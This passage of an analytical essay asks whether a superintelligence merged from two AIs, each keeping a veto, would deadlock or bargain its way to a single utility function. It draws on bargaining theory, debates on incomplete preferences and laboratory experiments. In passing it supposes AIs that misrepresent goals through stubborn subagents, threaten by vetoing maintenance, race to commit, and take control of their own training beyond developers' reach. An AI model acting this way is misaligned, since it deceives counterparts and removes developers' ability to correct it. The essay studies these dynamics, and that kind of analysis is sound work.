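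Suppose members A and B would each gain 1 today from switching to a new policy. With probability 1/2, conditions change tomorrow. A would then lose 6 under the new policy, but B would gain 2 and so would veto a return to the old one. If conditions don't change, the switch makes no further difference. A's expected gain from agreeing today is 1 − ½ × 6 = −2, so A refuses, and both miss today's gain of 1.

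A clause that automatically reverses the switch if conditions change would solve the problem. A would then gain 1 today and risk nothing tomorrow.

Side payments could also end the deadlock. If conditions reversed, A could pay B between 2 and 6 to agree to switch back. With a payment of 4, A's expected gain from switching today would be 1 − ½ × 4 = −1, and B's would be 1 + ½ × 4 = 3. B could therefore pay A between 1 and 3 today to agree to the switch. Dziuda and Loeper's argument assumes that members can't make such payments.

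Dziuda and Loeper (2011), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a legislature deciding on public spending. Every party may want to spend more in a recession, but fiscal conservatives may refuse because they expect the other side to block cuts when the economy recovers. The other side may refuse to cut spending in a boom for a similar reason.

In one numerical example, two players choose repeatedly between two policies, "left" and "right". One player leans clearly to the right on average, and the other is almost neutral. The same random shocks affect both players, and each discounts the future by 5% per period. They prefer different policies in 34% of periods but vote for different policies in 77%. Expecting disagreement makes the status quo more valuable, because it will last longer. Each player then defends its favourite status quo more stubbornly, which causes more disagreement.

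The published paper shows that, under certain conditions, players who are patient enough never reach an agreement, even if their preferences are arbitrarily similar. This is a serious concern for a merged superintelligence, because an AI with goals for the distant future could be far more patient than any legislator. Greater intelligence alone would not help, since each member's refusal is already a rational response to the other's.

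The unanimity requirement also contributes to the problem. Dziuda and Loeper found that the problem disappears under simple majority rule in their model, because the same middle voter decides whether to make a change and whether to undo it. When several members must consent, different voters can control the two decisions. In *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018), which builds on this point, a legislator whose consent is needed to introduce a policy may lose influence over its repeal, and so becomes less willing to introduce it.

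Dziuda and Loeper recommend either giving agreements an expiry date or tying the default to conditions. Many governments already tie defaults to conditions by letting total spending on unemployment benefits rise automatically with the number of people out of work. But an expiry date would undermine a coin toss between plans B and C, because the loser could undo the result by waiting for it to expire. The committee would need a clause that responds to changed conditions rather than one that simply gives a disappointed member another chance.

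### What AIs could fix by inspecting and binding each other

Both results about private information depend on members being able to hide their valuations. If two AIs could reliably read each other's goals, they would know whether a plan benefited them both and would have no reason to reject it for fear that the other was bluffing.

However, an AI that expects the other side to inspect its subagent has a reason to build a stubborn one. Suppose the AI that wants forests gives its subagent a goal that values idle land at 14 instead of 10. Although the telescope member can read this goal perfectly, the forest member will still reject any lottery that gives it less than 14. The highest acceptable probability of plan B then falls from 77% to 46%. To prevent this, each AI would have to compare the other's subagent with the AI that built it. Even that might not be enough, because the original AIs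 might have changed their own goals before the talks began.

Binding promises would help with the fear of a future veto. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem* that Coase's reasoning fails in politics because people in power can't bind themselves to future actions without an outside enforcer. The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* found that groups achieved better outcomes when they had more opportunities to make commitments. A merged AI might not need an outside enforcer if its own program automatically carried out the agreement, including any clause that reversed a policy. Its members might then also sign contracts that change the decision rule, as the restructuring claim predicts.

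Dziuda and Loeper point out that although a fixed default benefits the players jointly, each may want a different one. They suspect that negotiations over the rule could stall in the same way as negotiations over policy.

### Holding out, threats and races to commit

Even when members know each other's preferences, they still have to agree on how to divide the gains. In the lottery between B and C, one obvious compromise is an even chance of each plan. Another is to give both members the same gain over the default, which means choosing B with a probability of about 42%. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives B a probability of about 48%. The telescope member can defend 50% as fair and the forest member can defend 42%, and they can't settle which principle to use by getting better information.

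In a bargaining model by Rasmusen, the risk that talks break down pushes two parties towards an equal split. Being tough brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it has more to lose. In a version where a breakdown only delays agreement, the parties still lose some time before they reach that split.

Faster thinking wouldn't necessarily shorten the delay. A member that holds out to prove its patience has to wait until the delay causes losses, because an impatient member could also sit through a wait that loses nothing. If the losses build up slowly, as they would when land sits idle, a very fast AI might have to hold out as long as a slow one.

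A member that can make binding promises can also commit to a demand. Suppose the telescope member can commit to veto any lottery that gives B less than a 75% chance, and the forest member can commit to veto any that gives B more than a 25% chance. If neither commits, they settle on 50%. If only one commits, the other accepts its demand, since even an unfavorable lottery is better than the default. If both commit, every lottery is vetoed and they are deadlocked.

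| | Forest member stays flexible | Forest member commits |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope member stays flexible | Telescope 16, forest 13.5 | Telescope 11, forest 16.75 |
| Telescope member commits | Telescope 21, forest 10.25 | Telescope 10, forest 10 |

Each member wants to commit if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other commits. If they can see each other's commitments, whoever commits first wins, so both have a reason to hurry. If they must choose at the same time, one equilibrium has the telescope member committing with probability 13/14 and the forest member with probability 5/6. Both then commit about 77% of the time, so the committee usually deadlocks even though both members understand the game perfectly. These figures depend on how extreme the demands are. In two other equilibria, one member always commits and the other gives way, but each member prefers the one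 in which it commits.

A race to commit also leaves less time to learn what the other side will accept. If the telescope member hurriedly commits to an 80% chance of B, the forest member will expect only 9.6 and prefer the default. The deadlock will be permanent if the commitment is irrevocable.

One way to avoid such races is to make commitments conditional. A member could bind itself to accept 50% if the other does the same, and to veto everything else. This works if both choose the same number, but if they commit to different ideas of fairness, they are no better off than before.

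Threats are a related problem. Coase noted that the cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd just to be paid more for reducing it. A farmer who expects three steers will pay at most $6 to be rid of them all. Four steers would destroy $10 worth of crops, but the farmer will pay only up to $9 to be rid of them, because a fence at that price would keep them out. Coase regarded such threats as preliminaries to an agreement that don't affect the final size of the herd. They can still waste resources, and if the farmer refuses to pay, the cattle-raiser must either carry out the threat or back down.

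A member of a unanimous committee can't threaten to take a harmful action, because the others would veto it, but it can threaten to withhold consent. If a drought is about to damage the forest, the telescope member can refuse every rescue plan except the one with the most telescopes. It could even help cause such a crisis by vetoing routine maintenance. The forest member might adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, but it would have to distinguish threats from ordinary hard bargaining, and the telescope member has the same right to veto a plan in both cases.

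The two AIs have no such protection while negotiating the merger. If the terms of a merger with vetoes depended on who would win a war, as the weights do in Alexander's paperclip example, the stronger AI could demand a default that favoured its own subagent. Either AI could then improve its terms by arming itself before the talks, much as the cattle-raiser could improve his by buying a fourth steer.

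## The argument that a deadlocked committee will rewrite its own rules

Committee members can bargain over their vetoes as well as over plans. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that if the members expect future vetoes to hurt them all, they will agree in advance to give up some of those vetoes, and will keep doing so until the committee acts on a single utility function. Wentworth credits the idea to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Wentworth's earlier defence of committees had considered only direct trades, not contracts of this kind.

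### Trading vetoes before the offers arrive

In the post's example, David and John share a pizza. They agree about the best and worst toppings but disagree about three in between.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

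In a simple version, the pizza starts as mushroom or anchovy with equal chance, and a waiter then offers once to replace it with one of the other two toppings, each equally likely. If both keep their vetoes, a mushroom pizza changes only when the waiter offers pepperoni, and an anchovy pizza never changes.

Now suppose that, before they see the pizza, John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni.

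| | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with mushroom | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of ending with pepperoni | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of ending with anchovy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| David's expected utility | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John's expected utility | 1.75 | 2 |

The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into anchovy and the same number of anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The chance of anchovy stays the same, so the contract in effect replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, a change both members like. The committee also now has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. An agent that added David's and John's utilities would rank the toppings in the same order, with totals of 5, 4 and 3.

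The contract works only if the two promises balance. If the pizza starts as anchovy three times out of four, David would give up anchovy much more often than he gained it from John's promise, and would be better off with the vetoes (2.625) than with the contract (2.5). The post's solution is for John to give up his veto for certain, and for a random draw at signing to decide whether David gives up his, with a probability of 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, the other 1/4 goes from mushroom to pepperoni, and each member gains 0.125.

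Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to what they call strongly incomplete preferences. A committee has these if it prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. Raising the probability that John gives up a veto makes the third option more common, and raising the probability that David does makes it less common. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities keeps the third option as common as before and shifts some of the remaining probability from the worse option to the better one.

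If a committee has no such trio, its options fall into ranked groups. It has no preference between options in the same group, but it prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. The post concludes that a committee will have a reason to sign further contracts until it behaves like a utility maximiser.

This conclusion allows some gaps in the committee's preferences. If John has given up the veto but David's draw came out the other way, the committee ranks anchovy and pepperoni above mushroom but still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni, or pepperoni for anchovy. The post treats this as indifference plus a small reluctance to trade. But a slightly better pepperoni pizza, such as one with olives that both members like, would bring back strong incompleteness, because the committee couldn't rank anchovy against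 either version. When many options differ only slightly, most gaps probably give the members a reason to sign.

A reader objected that a randomised contract can still waste opportunities. Suppose the only offers are to swap mushroom for anchovy and, three times as often, anchovy for pepperoni. A balanced contract accepts the second kind of swap a third of the time, so the committee gets from mushroom to pepperoni only that often, even when the two offers arrive one after the other. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument only needs some contract to be better than the vetoes, even if it isn't the best possible contract.

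### When the members would sign

If David and John already know that the pizza is anchovy, David won't sign. John's promise about mushroom pizzas gives David nothing, and David's own promise would lower his expected utility from 3 to 2.5. None of the three toppings would give David more than anchovy does, so the deadlock continues unless John can offer David something else in exchange for his consent.

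Members are therefore most likely to sign before they know which vetoes they will need. For a merged superintelligence, that is probably while the two original AIs are designing it. But if those AIs could agree on such a contract and trust it, they would have little reason to give their successor vetoes. A successor with vetoes probably came from AIs that couldn't agree or didn't trust each other, and its members may inherit the same problem. However, its members may find promises easier to enforce than the original AIs did, because they share one program.

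The gain in the pizza example also depends on the waiter choosing the offers. If David and John could order for themselves, they would always replace mushroom with pepperoni and always keep anchovy. They would end up with pepperoni and anchovy half the time each, as under the contract, without giving up any vetoes. A superintelligence that writes its own proposals would need such contracts much less than a committee that can only accept or reject the proposals it is given.

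Contracts would still help with gains that depend on decisions made at different times. For example, both members of the land committee gain from a package that puts telescopes on almost all of one tract and trees on almost all of another. But if the committee decides about the telescope tract this year and the forest tract next year, the forest member will veto this year's plan unless it can rely on the telescope member's consent next year.

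The argument is more complicated if members look ahead. In the post's model, members vote on each offer as if there would never be another, yet they sign contracts for the sake of future offers. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is inconsistent, but suggest it could describe a system whose members vote short-sightedly while a designer or a training process adjusts their preferences beforehand. Members who look ahead should value each pizza partly for what they could later trade it for. If vegetarians nearby are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth more than its taste alone. That extra value falls as time runs out or the vegetarians leave, so the contract has to specify how to respond to changing circumstances.

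The argument also depends on the members agreeing about which offers are likely. Suppose David thinks the pizza will start as anchovy with probability 3/4, and John thinks the probability is 1/4. David expects to give up a lot of anchovy and John expects to give up a lot of mushroom, so each demands more than the other will accept. In this example, no balance of promises satisfies both if David's odds of an anchovy start are more than four times John's, and here they are nine times John's. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that members with different beliefs could use bets or insurance to reach a deal. David and John would need something other than pizza to bet with, because each already has a veto that protects him in the situation he thinks more likely.

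Finally, the members need a way to enforce the contract, because David would rather break his promise when the waiter offers to replace an anchovy pizza with pepperoni. If a merged AI's own program carries out the contract, and changing the program requires unanimous consent, neither member can back out alone, although the same veto over rule changes makes the contract hard to sign in the first place.

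### Getting everyone to agree to the new rules

That veto brings back the problems of ordinary bargaining. When the pizza starts as anchovy three times out of four, both members gain if John gives up the veto for certain and David gives it up with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6, David gets the whole gain, and at 2/3, John does. Both want to sign an agreement, but they have opposite preferences about what that probability should be. The post acknowledges that the committee could keep its wasteful rules if this bargaining fails.

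One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* added that contracts may take considerable resources to make, and that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives a reason rational members might fail to sign a worthwhile one when they can hide their preferences. Another noted that members might dislike negotiating or using a lottery, and so prefer to leave the rules alone.

Members also have more reason to hold out over a rule change than over a plan, because new rules will affect every later decision. But they know less about whom a general rule will favour, which is why Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree on such rules more easily than on particular policies. A committee could start with a contract that covers one kind of decision for a limited time, and extend it if both members have benefited.

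Irreversible decisions are harder. A reader imagined John and David starving on a desert island when a boat arrives with room for one. Neither would agree to let the other go, and the survivor couldn't compensate the loser afterwards. They could toss a coin, since a half chance of rescue is better than none, but the loser would have nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. A merged AI would face a similar problem if it had to decide which of its members to delete. Its members would need a program that carried out the result even if the loser objected.

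Someone outside the committee might also change the rules without its consent. Developers who retrained a merged AI to act faster could weaken its members' vetoes even if every member objected. Wentworth and Lorell mention that designers or training could complete a system's preferences. But once a superintelligence controls its own training, any further change would again need the members' consent.

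The post suggests looking for evidence in markets, which Wentworth had earlier compared to committees. If contracts could make all the traders better off, someone could earn money by arranging them. But most economists deny that a single utility function can summarise a typical market, so either these profits are going unclaimed or the contracts cost too much to arrange. This is weak evidence about merged AIs, which might be able to arrange contracts much more easily. The evidence about markets is also uncertain, because a reader who had reviewed the economics literature found no general result on whether markets have complete preferences.

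### Avoiding waste without completing the preferences

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher whose shutdown proposal relies on incomplete preferences, denies that agents with such preferences must waste anything. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems that AI safety researchers often cite to show that agents who don't maximise expected utility will harm their own interests, and argues that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, gives conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility, but it implies nothing about what happens to an agent that violates them. The complete class theorem, also cited, assumes complete preferences.

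The remaining problem is money pumps. Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against a lost wedding album. They might trade the egg for the album, and then pay a dollar to trade the album back for the egg. Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. This rules out the second trade, because having the egg and a dollar less is worse than having kept the egg. It also doesn't require the owner to act against any preference, because they have none between the album and the egg with a dollar less.

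A committee with vetoes already avoids losses of this kind, but it can miss gains. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, then swap that for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep the mushroom pizza even though both prefer pepperoni.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed a rule called Caprice that avoids this. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and rejects any sequence if another is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It would reject keeping the mushroom pizza, because trading all the way to pepperoni is better by both utility functions.

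Thornley argued that this leaves no pressure on an agent to complete its preferences. An agent that knows the pepperoni offer is coming can get the gain by following Caprice, and one that doesn't know won't realise it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth replied that real agents are usually between these two cases, because they plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers they will get.

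Thornley answered that an agent can also compare plans whose results are uncertain. Suppose that after David and John swap mushroom for anchovy, the pepperoni offer arrives with probability p. If they are sure to accept it, John's expected value is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom pizza. So John gains from the plan if p > 1/2, and David gains whatever p is.

This works better for a single agent with gaps in its preferences than for a committee. Once the single agent has an anchovy pizza, it has no preference against swapping it for pepperoni, so it can follow the plan without any sacrifice. On the committee, David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so he will veto the second swap. John can foresee this, so he will veto the first. The arbitrary choice in Caprice doesn't help John either, because the agent may stop at anchovy, which John likes least. The committee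 could get the gain if David made a binding promise about the second swap. The promise is still a contract, but it covers only one sequence of trades and doesn't require a complete ranking.

Another commenter argued that an agent should always prefer a plan that never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better. If "never worse" includes cases the agent can't rank, the agent's preferences become circular. The agent would prefer the album to a coin toss that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails, and would prefer that toss to the egg. By the same reasoning with the egg and the album swapped, the agent would prefer the egg to another toss, and that toss to the album.

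In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody finds a similar conflict for the weaker principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate transitivity, the requirement that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A committee can avoid the problem if each member compares expected utilities, because each member's ranking is then complete and can't go in a circle.

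*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a more general defence. The agent takes the plans that are acceptable to it now and excludes any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen.

An agent like this might still end up with complete preferences in practice, because its past choices restrict its later ones. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited. If a mule that can't compare hay with water keeps finding bales and buckets it hadn't imagined, its earlier choices may rule out some of the poorer ones. But as long as its preferences are consistent, it never has to rank the best bale against the best bucket.

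Wentworth objected that once the mule has set off towards the hay, it acts as if it preferred hay. Petersen replied that the mule chose arbitrarily and might choose water next time. They were partly discussing different things. Wentworth cared about what the agent does after choosing a plan, while Petersen cared about which plans it was willing to choose. A committee that adopted whole plans could act decisively while carrying one out and deadlock only when it needed a new one.

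Petersen's proofs concern a single agent with gaps in its preferences. In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen said that such an agent isn't the same as a group of subagents, and that collusion between subagents looked like the main obstacle to building one from them. The proofs therefore show that gaps needn't be wasteful, but not that committee members would refuse to trade their vetoes.

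A committee may even resist filling the gaps in its preferences more than a single agent does. Thornley conceded in the comments on the earlier post that an agent may have no reason to preserve its gaps, because filling one in never leads it to a choice it disprefers. But a committee member with a veto often does have a reason to preserve them. For example, David would lose by giving up his veto once the pizza is anchovy.

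*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) cites Petersen's result but also makes a different objection, that a utility function can value actions as well as outcomes. For example, a designer could give an agent a utility of 1 for doing whatever some other agent would do and 0 for anything else. By that standard, a unanimous committee already maximises a utility function, one that gives 1 to any action its members would let through. The claim that the committee will come to act on a single utility function therefore means something only if the function ranks outcomes, such as pizzas or uses of land.

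### What a weighted-sum successor would look like

If the members do agree to act on one utility function over outcomes, Harsanyi's theorem suggests a weighted sum of their own. To see why, suppose we plot every policy the land committee could adopt, with the telescope member's utility on the horizontal axis and the forest member's on the vertical. Since the committee can also choose between policies by tossing a coin, the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. On the upper right edge of the shape, neither member can gain without the other losing. At any chosen point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights, and no reachable point has a higher weighted sum than the chosen point.

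Weights alone don't always determine what the successor will do. Suppose the members want an even coin toss between plan A, worth 16 to the telescope member and 15 to the forest member, and plan B, worth 26 and 7. The toss would give them 21 and 11 on average. It is optimal only if the weights are 4/9 for the telescope member and 5/9 for the forest member. But with those weights, A, B and every coin toss between them have the same weighted total, so the successor has no reason to pick the even toss over the others.

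The members can solve this by tossing a coin to set the weights before they build the successor. If it comes up heads, they give the forest member a weight slightly above 5/9, and the successor chooses A. If it comes up tails, they give that member slightly less than 5/9, and the successor chooses B. Either way, the successor is an ordinary weighted-sum agent, and the losing member has no veto to undo the result.

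When the parties have different beliefs, the weights have to shift towards whichever party predicted better. Critch and Russell's cake example, in which Alice was 90% sure of a red cake and Bob 90% sure of a green one, shows how large the shift is. If the parties start with equal weights, their robot should maximise

½ × (Alice's expected utility by her beliefs) + ½ × (Bob's expected utility by his beliefs).

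Each expectation is a sum over the possible colours. The red-cake part is ½ × 0.9 × U_Alice + ½ × 0.1 × U_Bob. Once the cake turns out red, the robot therefore acts as if Alice had nine times Bob's weight. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it equally scores (0.9 + 0.1) × 20 = 20. In general, the robot multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that party had given to what happened.

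This can quickly remove a party's influence. If Alice and Bob disagreed in the same way about ten independent cakes and all ten were red, Alice's weight would be about 3.5 billion times Bob's. Bob would have agreed to this beforehand because he expected green cakes. A member that kept a veto would block the shift in weight as soon as it started losing, so two AIs that wanted to benefit from such a bet would have to give up their vetoes over its results.

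### Coalitions without vetoes

The members could also give up their vetoes without adopting a single utility function. A weighted sum requires someone to know the utilities, but if the two AIs are neural networks, their goals may not exist in a form that anyone can read and add up. Asking the members to report their own utilities gives each a reason to exaggerate. Founders who can't foresee every decision may also want each member to keep some control over the unexpected ones, instead of relying entirely on weights chosen at the start.

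They could agree on a procedure instead. One member could control decisions about rock and the other decisions about soil, or they could draw lots each time to see who decides. They could also divide land by having one member split it into two parts and the other choose between them. The member that divides can make the parts equally valuable by its own standards, so it gets at least half the value without revealing its goals. None of these procedures can deadlock, since one member decides at every step.

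Procedures like these can be wasteful. If the land committee draws lots, the telescope member will choose B when it wins, and the forest member will choose C. On average, the telescope member gets 16 and the forest member gets 13.5. Plan A would have given the telescope member the same 16 and the forest member 15. Separate control has a similar problem, because one member may build a road where the other was about to plant trees.

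The members would then have a reason to make further contracts, such as a promise that whoever wins the draw will choose a compromise. With enough of these contracts, they would get the same results as a weighted-sum agent. They might stop well before then if each feared that a single merged agent would later neglect its interests. They might also have little reason to merge their goals if dividing resources and trading got them most of the gains. In either case, the veto could disappear while the members kept separate goals and continued to compete for control of particular decisions.

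## Laboratory experiments with people under unanimity rule

Buchanan and Tullock expected members with vetoes to hold out for more, wasting time and losing deals. Economists have tested this by giving small groups some money to divide and changing only the number of votes a proposal needs. A group that never agrees gets nothing, so any split that gives everyone a share leaves every member better off. A failure to agree therefore cannot be due to a lack of acceptable options.

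### Dividing a shrinking pot

Most of the experiments use a game devised by David Baron and John Ferejohn. A computer picks one member at random to propose how to split a pot, and everybody votes. If enough members accept, every member gets the proposed share and the game ends. Otherwise the pot shrinks and the computer picks a proposer again.

In the simplest equilibrium of this game, nobody rejects a proposal. Suppose three members are dividing a pot that loses 10% after each failed vote. A member who rejects a proposal can expect a third of the remaining 90%, which is 30% of the original pot, so an offer of 30% is just enough to win their vote. Under unanimity, the proposer offers 30% to each of the others and keeps 40%. Under majority rule, the proposer offers 30% to one of them, gives the other nothing and keeps 70%.

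In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students play this game in groups of three with a pot of £20. Each student played 15 games with changing partners. In their 2014 paper, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, 101 students played in groups of three or seven, and each failed vote halved the pot.

In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) had groups of three bargain without a fixed procedure. Members saw a triangle of circles on a screen, and each circle represented one way to divide €30. Anyone could click on any circle at any time, and the game ended when enough members had stayed on the same circle for five seconds. The pot shrank by 10% every ten seconds.

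In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, Agranov and Tergiman (2018) had groups of five bargain over a pot worth $5, which lost 20% of its value after each failed vote. Every session required unanimity. In half of the sessions, members could send each other messages before the proposer made an offer.

| Experiment | Rule | First proposals that failed | Money lost | Final splits that were equal |
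|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Vanberg, 3 members, pot shrinks 10% | Majority | 13% | 1% | 12% |
| | Unanimity | 30% | 3% | 79% |
| Miller and Vanberg, 3 members, pot halves | Majority | 12% | 6% | – |
| | Unanimity | 26% | 13% | – |
| Miller and Vanberg, 7 members, pot halves | Majority | 25% | 13% | – |
| | Unanimity | 33% | 17% | – |
| Tremewan and Vanberg, 3 members | Majority | 25% | 4% | 14% |
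| | Unanimity | 46% | 15% | 90% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, 5 members, no messages | Unanimity | 44% | 15% | 29% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, 5 members, messages | Unanimity | 7% | 1% | 95% |

Tremewan and Vanberg's groups held no formal votes, so their failure rate is the share of games that lasted more than ten seconds. The losses for Miller and Vanberg's experiments are estimates, equal to the failure rate times the shrinkage of the pot, without counting later votes. Agranov and Tergiman's figures come from the last five of 15 games. The figures for the experiment in which the pot halved are for proposals instead of final splits. Under unanimity, proposers asked on average for 1.07 times an equal share in groups of three and 1.28 times in groups of seven.

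In every comparison, proposals failed more often under unanimity. The experiments are small, and the difference in the 2013 experiment was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). But the same pattern appeared in Oxford and Vienna, with and without a fixed procedure. The amount of money lost is weaker evidence about committees in general, because the experimenters chose how fast the pot shrank. Similar failure rates lead to much larger losses when each failure halves the pot than when it removes 10%.

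These losses come from delay, since all but one of Tremewan and Vanberg's 420 games ended in agreement within the three-minute limit. The exception was a unanimity game in which one member never clicked on anything. If the rule had been to act unless somebody objected, the other two could have settled without that member.

### Why members said no

Unanimity could cause delay because a proposal needs more votes, or because members with a veto become more demanding. The 2013 experiment found some evidence of the second effect. Members offered about 30%, which theory predicts they will accept, rejected the offer 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that members are more cautious about rejecting offers under majority rule because the next proposer might leave them out.

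Holding out earned these members very little. In 22 cases, a member voted against a proposal under unanimity and the group had to bargain again. The rejected offers averaged 28% of the pot, and the next offers to the same people averaged 32%. But the group's pot had shrunk by 10%, so the new offers were worth about 29% of the original pot, a gain of about one percentage point.

The 2014 experiment mostly failed to confirm that a veto makes people more demanding. After Miller and Vanberg accounted for the offers members made each other, the voting rule had no consistent effect on individual votes. In groups of seven, members accepted 75% of offers below an equal share under unanimity, compared with 51% under majority rule. Only groups of three showed some sign of tougher behaviour. Most of the extra delay under unanimity probably arose because proposers asked for more than an equal share,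 some members refused to accept less than one, and a single refusal was enough to block a proposal.

Unanimity also caused more delay in Tremewan and Vanberg's game, where there was no advantage from being picked as proposer by the computer, so resentment of that advantage is probably not the full explanation. Some members tried to get more than a third by waiting. Someone succeeded in 19 games, but in 18 of those the pot had shrunk before the group agreed. Tremewan and Vanberg estimate that a member who always clicked on circles giving them more than a third would earn an average of about 24% of the original pot, compared with about 32% for one who always clicked on the equal split.

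Giving a veto to only one member also delayed agreement in an experiment by Kagel, Sung and Winter, which Miller and Vanberg describe. The committee had three members and otherwise decided by majority rule. The member with the veto received a larger share.

### Larger groups

In the 2014 experiment, groups of seven passed 67% of proposals under unanimity, far more than the voting in smaller groups would suggest. Members of three-person groups accepted 84% of the proposals other members made under the same rule. If the six members of a seven-person group who hadn't made the proposal each accepted it with that probability, independently of one another, it would pass only 35% of the time.

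Part of the reason is that members of the larger groups accepted 91% of proposals. Votes were also not independent, because several members could reject the same greedy proposal, and one rejection was already enough to block it.

Buchanan and Tullock had also conjectured that larger groups would suffer more from a switch to unanimity. Miller and Vanberg found no sign of this. Unanimity lowered the pass rate of proposals by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by 8 points in groups of seven. This is consistent with Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem that approval becomes very unlikely in large groups, because the theorem assumes members can hide how much they value a project, whereas everyone in the experiment knew what each share was worth.

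### What happens when members talk

When Agranov and Tergiman's groups could not exchange messages, the share of proposals that failed rose from 6% in the first game to 44% in the last five. Over the same period, the share of proposals that were equal splits fell from 44% to 7.5%. An equal share was 50 tokens, and the average amount proposers demanded for themselves rose from 57 to 68. The proposals that failed gave the proposer 74 on average.

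When members could exchange messages, 88% of proposals in the last five games were equal splits. Most conversations were public. Of those about the game, 80% included appeals to fairness, and in 21% members asked for something for themselves. Some groups exchanged no messages before the proposal even though they could, yet more than 80% of their proposals were also equal splits, and more than 90% passed. By then the players seem to have learned a norm that worked without further discussion.

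Talking can help members settle on one of the many divisions they all prefer to no agreement, although in theory it should make no difference in this game, because everyone already knows the rules and what everyone wants. Its effect depends on the voting rule. In *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that messages increased the proposer's share under majority rule. Members who could be left out competed for a place in the majority by offering to accept less. Under unanimity, nobody can be left out, so members have no reason to undercut each other.

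Talking can also cause delay. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of conversation raised the chance that the game would end before anyone made a proposal. Groups talked longer under unanimity than under majority rule, so communication may reduce delay less when time is short.

An equal split is also unusually easy to identify when a group is dividing cash, whereas the telescope and forest members have no such obvious compromise. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Legislative bargaining with joint production* (2019), groups of three earned the money together before dividing it. Under unanimity, every proposal and agreement fell between an equal split and a split in proportion to what each member had contributed. These two ideas of fairness narrowed the disagreement but didn't settle it. Two AIs that brought different amounts of power to a merger might disagree in a similar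 way, and talking might help them less than it helped students dividing tokens.

### When it pays to wait

Refusing a deal can also benefit the whole group. Suppose three members can divide 12 now or wait for a pot that will be worth 15 on average. Each expects 5 from waiting. Under unanimity, a proposer settling now would have to give the other two 5 each and keep only 2, so the proposer waits. Under majority rule, the proposer can give one member 5 and keep 7. The group then settles early, and its members get 3 less in total than they could expect from waiting.

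Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, compared unanimity with majority rule using pots whose future size was uncertain. Unanimity was more efficient where theory predicted that majority rule would lead groups to settle too early, and the two rules did about equally well where theory predicted no difference. An earlier version, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), reported that unjustified delays were rare under unanimity. Delays were frequent in the experiments with shrinking pots, so how much harm a veto does seems to depend a good deal on whether opportunities tend to improve or get worse.

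### Juries: the same goal but different evidence

In the experiments described so far, the members know the same facts but want different things. Jurors may all want the right verdict and still disagree because they have different evidence. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that jurors each vote on their own evidence and are independently right more than half the time.

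Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted in 1998 that unanimous juries would do worse, because jurors would stop voting on their own evidence. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each of six jurors privately sees a clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Conviction requires all six votes. One juror's clue points to innocence, but that juror's vote matters only if the other five vote to convict. If those five are following their clues, five clues point to guilt and one to innocence, which makes the defendant about 97% likely to be guilty. The juror should therefore vote to convict.

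If every juror reasoned this way, however, a vote to convict would no longer provide any information about the evidence. In equilibrium, jurors whose clues point to innocence vote to convict about 65% of the time. The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 19% of the time, compared with 7% if four votes are enough and the jurors follow their clues. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches 23% under unanimity and zero under majority rule.

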